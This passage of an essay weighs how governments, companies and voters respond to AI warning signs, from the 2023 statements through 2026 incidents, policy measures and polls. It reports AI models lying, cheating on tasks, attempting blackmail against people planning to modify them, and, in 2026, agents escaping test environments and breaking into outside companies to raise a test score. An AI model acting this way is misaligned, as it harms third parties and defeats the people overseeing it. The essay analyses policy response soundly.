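Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that people would be frightened at the right time. Researchers have already seen models lie, cheat on tasks and, in artificial laboratory settings, try to escape or to blackmail people who planned to modify them. They write that the response has been "a collective shrug", although in 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI did such things. Each incident was minor or open to a harmless explanation, and a slightly worse one no longer counts as news. They expect this response to continue until an escape attempt succeeds.

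Yudkowsky and Soares use gain-of-function research as their main historical example, the same field that Barnett's reader had named. Experts had worried about laboratory leaks before 2020, and after the outbreak many considered it possible that Covid had begun with one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance of this should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments, yet in August 2025 such research continued largely unhindered around the world. Martin had used the same pandemic as evidence of how strongly people react. Both points are right, since governments closed whole economies to slow a virus that was already spreading but did not close a small field of research that might produce another.

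Learning from an accident also requires understanding it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line, and redesigned the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when an AI behaves badly, its developers cannot find the fault in this way, so they simply retrain the AI until the behaviour becomes rare. Even a company that takes a warning seriously may therefore not know what to change, which would keep e low.

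The "shrug" is the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. People who ignored every early sign would not have made the public statements or adopted the government measures of 2023, which came before any large AI accident. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't rule out a strong reaction. They compare a possible one to the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which Iraq had not carried out. Some officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. They write that a minor AI disaster could similarly lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in governments around the world have prepared beforehand.

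### Social response in a numerical estimate

JWS wanted estimates of existential risk to include the effectiveness of governance and the attention of politicians, and complained that some prominent models of AI progress left out politics entirely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), which Martin wrote with Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander a few months before Barnett's essay, includes the social response in two places.

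The model is based on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 5% by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. One step is that the human response to an AI causing a catastrophe is not enough to stop it from taking over. A user who halves the probability of this step also halves the total, to 2.5%. But the step covers only what people do once a misaligned system is already causing great harm. The effect of regulation that keeps such a system off the market belongs in the earlier step about whether anyone deploys it, so a user has to split one judgement about society across several inputs.

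Sleepwalk bias appears in the other part of the model, among general reasons to trust or distrust such predictions. Martin and his co-authors present it as one possible cause of inaccurate forecasts about existential risk. They think deep expertise might overcome the bias, but that outsiders judging such arguments should correct for it. The model has no separate number for this correction. Some entries in this part only record considerations for the user, who then judges what the outside arguments imply overall and how much weight to give them against Carlsmith's chain. Users who have already assumed a vigorous response in the chain should be careful not to lower the estimate again for the same efforts.

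The model's write-up also explains how the structure of an estimate can favour one side. Carlsmith's chain requires several things to go wrong before a catastrophe, while Soares and others list several things that must all go right for humanity to survive. The write-up suggests that the second structure makes more sense to someone who thinks civilisation reacts in fixed ways and so drifts towards disaster unless something intervenes. Someone who expects people to improvise will see many routes to safety, including some nobody has planned. A comment under *Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* describes a similar split, between people who believe that civilisation is inadequate to such problems and people who attribute that belief to sleepwalk bias. The commenter also expected the most pessimistic group to think alignment the hardest, so views about society's response are difficult to separate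 in practice from views about alignment's difficulty.

### Who caused the response

Barnett believed that society was responding to AI mostly of its own accord. He wrote that the timing of the events of 2023 strongly suggested that impressive new language models had prompted them, rather than any special push by effective altruists. Ulrik Horn questioned this in a reply to the essay, suggesting that policy might be moving partly because people worried about AI had spent years funding and doing the work. He pointed to a ranking of think tanks on AI that placed two organisations concerned with existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, above the much older Chatham House. He thought politicians might pay less attention to AI or make worse decisions if such organisations lost their money or staff.

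Siebe Rozendal warned against relying on the ranking, which also placed some rather obscure institutes high, but he agreed with the general point. He argued that earlier work had made the worry about AI risk credible and made it easy for scientists such as Hinton and Bengio to read the arguments and speak openly about their concerns.

Timing alone cannot show whether ChatGPT or earlier advocacy caused governments to respond. Years of warnings had led to little government action before ChatGPT, which suggests that the technology was the trigger. But the arguments and organisations were already there when it appeared, so nobody has seen how governments would have reacted without them. Nonprofits organised both of the large public statements of 2023. Even Martin's example of a government acting without being forced to, the British institute's plan to test for deception, fits Horn's account quite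 well because, as Martin noted, the institute intended to work with organisations like Apollo Research, whose staff were already extremely concerned about such behaviour.

Horn's objection barely weakens Schubert's thesis, which is about how much people do to avert disasters, including the people who worry most. Martin and his co-authors make this explicit when they advise forecasters to allow for action in response to warnings, including the forecaster's own. Suppose that the risk is 50% without determined action, and that such action would reduce it by 80%, to 10%. If action is 50% likely without the worried people's work and 90% likely with it, the overall risk is 30% without their work and 14% with it. A forecaster who announces 30% because she left out her own movement's work has underestimated the response.

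The objection is more serious for Barnett's claim that substantial regulation will come "by default". In this example the risk stays at 14% only as long as the worried people keep working. Barnett wanted them to put less effort into winning public support for regulation and more into its content, not to stop altogether. Whether that is good advice depends on how much of the support would survive without their efforts. We can't tell from the events of 2023, because the worried people never stopped.

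## Whether attention became action, 2024 to 2026

Harrison Durland doubted that the political interest of 2023 would lead to much. On 6 November 2023, four days after the Bletchley summit ended, he replied to Barnett that case studies, or a base rate, would be useful for judging how often "political gesturing and talking" leads to real action. He worried that governments would delay action, water it down or divert it to risks that don't threaten human survival, and then move on to the next crisis. He granted that the preceding weeks should make people who expected nothing useful from governments, such as Nate Soares, less pessimistic.

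The three years since then are a single case, so they can't give a base rate, but each of Durland's fears can be checked against them.

### Worry without priority

Many American voters think AI could end humanity, but very few treat it as a leading political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely, 25% of all respondents, left AI out of their top two.

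About 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and ranked it as a top issue. Among those who expected extinction, about 7% ranked AI as a top issue, compared with 6% of voters in general. Allowing for rounding, believing that AI would probably kill everyone had almost no bearing on whether a voter made it a priority.

The headline's "don't care" goes too far. A voter may put rent and health care first and AI third, and people often give pollsters dramatic answers they wouldn't bet on. But a politician who ignored AI in June 2026 risked few votes, which is close to Schubert's condition of low salience.

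Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found little strong evidence that the prominent warnings since ChatGPT had made people more interested in regulating AI. The share of people who said in various polls that they were concerned about losing control of AI held steady at around 60%. But few people searched the web for "AI extinction", and almost nobody searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data is a rough guide, because search-trend tools usually scale their figures to the highest point, so one large spike can make earlier searches look negligible.

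Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last of the six themes. The researchers want to mobilise the public, and people who find a message compelling won't necessarily write to a member of Congress. Still, the test suggests that voters who do press for action on AI will focus on something other than extinction, which is the diversion Durland feared.

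Attention to extinction risk may also have faded as people got used to the technology. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast introduction from March 2026, recalls the warnings of 2023 and continues, "And then: we moved on." People had started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties. A podcast introduction is weak evidence, but it fits the objection to Schubert's guess about crying wolf, which is that useful products make warnings look wrong.

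Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, expected opinion to move fast once a danger became real. He compared this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Overturning it was already unpopular, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022. The Argument's poll closed seven weeks before the first big AI incident of the summer, so it can't show whether that incident had a similar effect.

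Governments can act on an issue even when it gets little public attention. In 2023 they signed declarations and founded institutes while hardly anyone was searching for "AI regulation". Trippenbach and colleagues point out that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when the public isn't paying much attention to an issue. They can act without waiting for voters, but their successors can also undo what they did without voters minding much.

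### What became of the 2023 measures

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. This ended the order's reporting requirements for AI companies.

The two government institutes survived under new names. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias and free speech. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against what the government saw as burdensome foreign rules. This was only partly a diversion, because a model that can hack well or help someone make a pathogen matters to anyone worried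 about extinction, and almost any stricter regime would need staff who can test for such abilities.

The international AI summits moved further away from safety. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and neither the United States nor Britain signed its declaration. Vice President JD Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. India hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

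Lawmakers in the European Union and California passed binding rules, although events in Washington and at the summits fit Durland's view. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, but negotiators added the rules for these models later. Even so, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone other parts of the Act. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

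### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

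Attention to the OpenAI case lasted beyond the first few days. Five weeks later the company published a technical report on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own 91-page report. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, this started a new argument about whether lawmakers should quickly develop ways to control the pace of AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that LessWrong readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose".

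Whether the incidents caused what came next varies from case to case. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure but two days before Anthropic's first. The signatories asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later.

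The letter's organisers had probably started before news of the breach broke, since a week is a short time in which to agree on a text across rival companies and gather more than a thousand names. The letter doesn't mention the breach. It is about AI systems that take over AI research, and Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause on 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited that earlier research and not the incident. Still, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, introduced it in his newsletter with the line "After the warning shots come the pleas", and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) places it "in the wake of" the breach.

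The breach may still have brought in signatures and made the letter harder to ignore. One OpenAI signatory wrote that "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that before the breach he had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe problems. David Krueger, an AI researcher whom Nolan interviewed, guessed that many people felt a general unease with several causes.

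OpenAI's pauses are a much clearer case. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Giving up training time while racing competitors is a real sacrifice, though only the company decides when a pause ends.

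In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Several companies had reported incidents by then, but Anthropic had already asked in June for a way to pause, so the incidents were at most one of Amodei's reasons.

### Orders, pledges and proposals

The U.S. government had begun to restrict AI models before the July disclosure. In April Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and Axios credits the announcement with pushing the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two later models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. After officials found similar capabilities in GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to delay its full release and split it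 into restricted tiers.

These measures were compulsory and came before any public disaster, which counts against the idea that governments do nothing until it is too late. But they hardly amounted to a safety regime, because officials acted case by case, with few published rules, and could lift a restriction as easily as they had imposed it.

The administration responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and a vague reference to future laws. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".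 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force.

The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day. In early December, none of these deadlines had passed, so it was too soon to tell whether the companies had kept their commitments. The companies also choose and pay their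 auditors, which gives auditors who want to keep their contracts a reason to be lenient.

Amodei wanted laws instead. In November he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge has some basis, because a rich company can afford inspections that would badly hurt a small rival. But the proposed power to block training would fall most heavily on companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Even if Amodei's motives were selfish, the rules could still be good, so each proposal should be judged by its effects on safety and competition.

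China may arrive at binding rules by another route. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. These measures are still only planned, and the law's relevance to existential risk will depend on what it contains.

| Measure | Legal force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
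| **Biden's executive order (2023)** | Binding | Revoked in January 2025 |
| **EU rules for general-purpose models** | Binding | Began to apply in August 2025 |
| **U.S. restrictions on particular models (2026)** | Binding, case by case | Anthropic's models restored after several weeks |
| **White House Accord (2026)** | Voluntary | First deadline on 31 December |
| **Amodei's plan (2026)** | Binding if passed | Proposal |
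| **Chinese AI legislation** | Binding if passed | Announced, not enacted |

Barnett's forecast for 2035 was about American regulations, so an auditor hired under the Accord would not fulfil it.

### Hobbhahn's story and the summer of 2026

Schubert does not appear to have commented on any of these events, so their bearing on his exchange with Hobbhahn has to be inferred. They support Schubert on the narrow question of whether people would forget a frightening AI incident within a week. In December, nineteen weeks after the July breach, the companies discussed with the White House a control meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is almost exactly what had happened in July. If officials and companies still remembered a break-in after that long, it is hard to believe that they would forget a thousand deaths within a week.

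Schubert's reason, that people would expect worse to come, also holds up fairly well. The employees' letter is almost entirely about what AI may soon be able to do rather than damage already done.

Two things weaken the test. New disclosures kept arriving through August and September, so it doesn't show whether people would have remembered the first case without them. Also, the people known to have remembered it were journalists, officials and employees of AI companies, while Hobbhahn was writing about the public. The Argument's poll came too early to show what the public thought of the case.

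The other half of Hobbhahn's forecast, that laws would stay weak and AI safety would become a culture-war issue, has been more accurate so far. By early December 2026 the incidents had led to no new federal law in the United States, only the voluntary Accord. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman". Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that the task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". But four and a half months is a short time for a legislature to act, and the governments in Hobbhahn's forecast had years.

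Competition also explains some of the gap between alarm and law. The letter's signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is Schubert's condition of conflict or free-riding. More alarm does not remove it, because a company that fears its own models may fear a rival's just as much.

After the pauses, the export controls and the Accord, humanity's reaction to AI warning signs is no longer the "no response" that Yudkowsky and Soares described on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*. Their worry that people would draw the wrong lesson has more support. On the Monday after OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and organisations to share open security tools. Platformer traces the alliance to frustration that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself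 and had to turn to Chinese ones. Better defences would help the next company that a model attacks, but they wouldn't make models less likely to attack. Soares similarly complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" in the employees' letter let readers think of models that break into companies, while the signatories could be thinking of machines that replace humanity.
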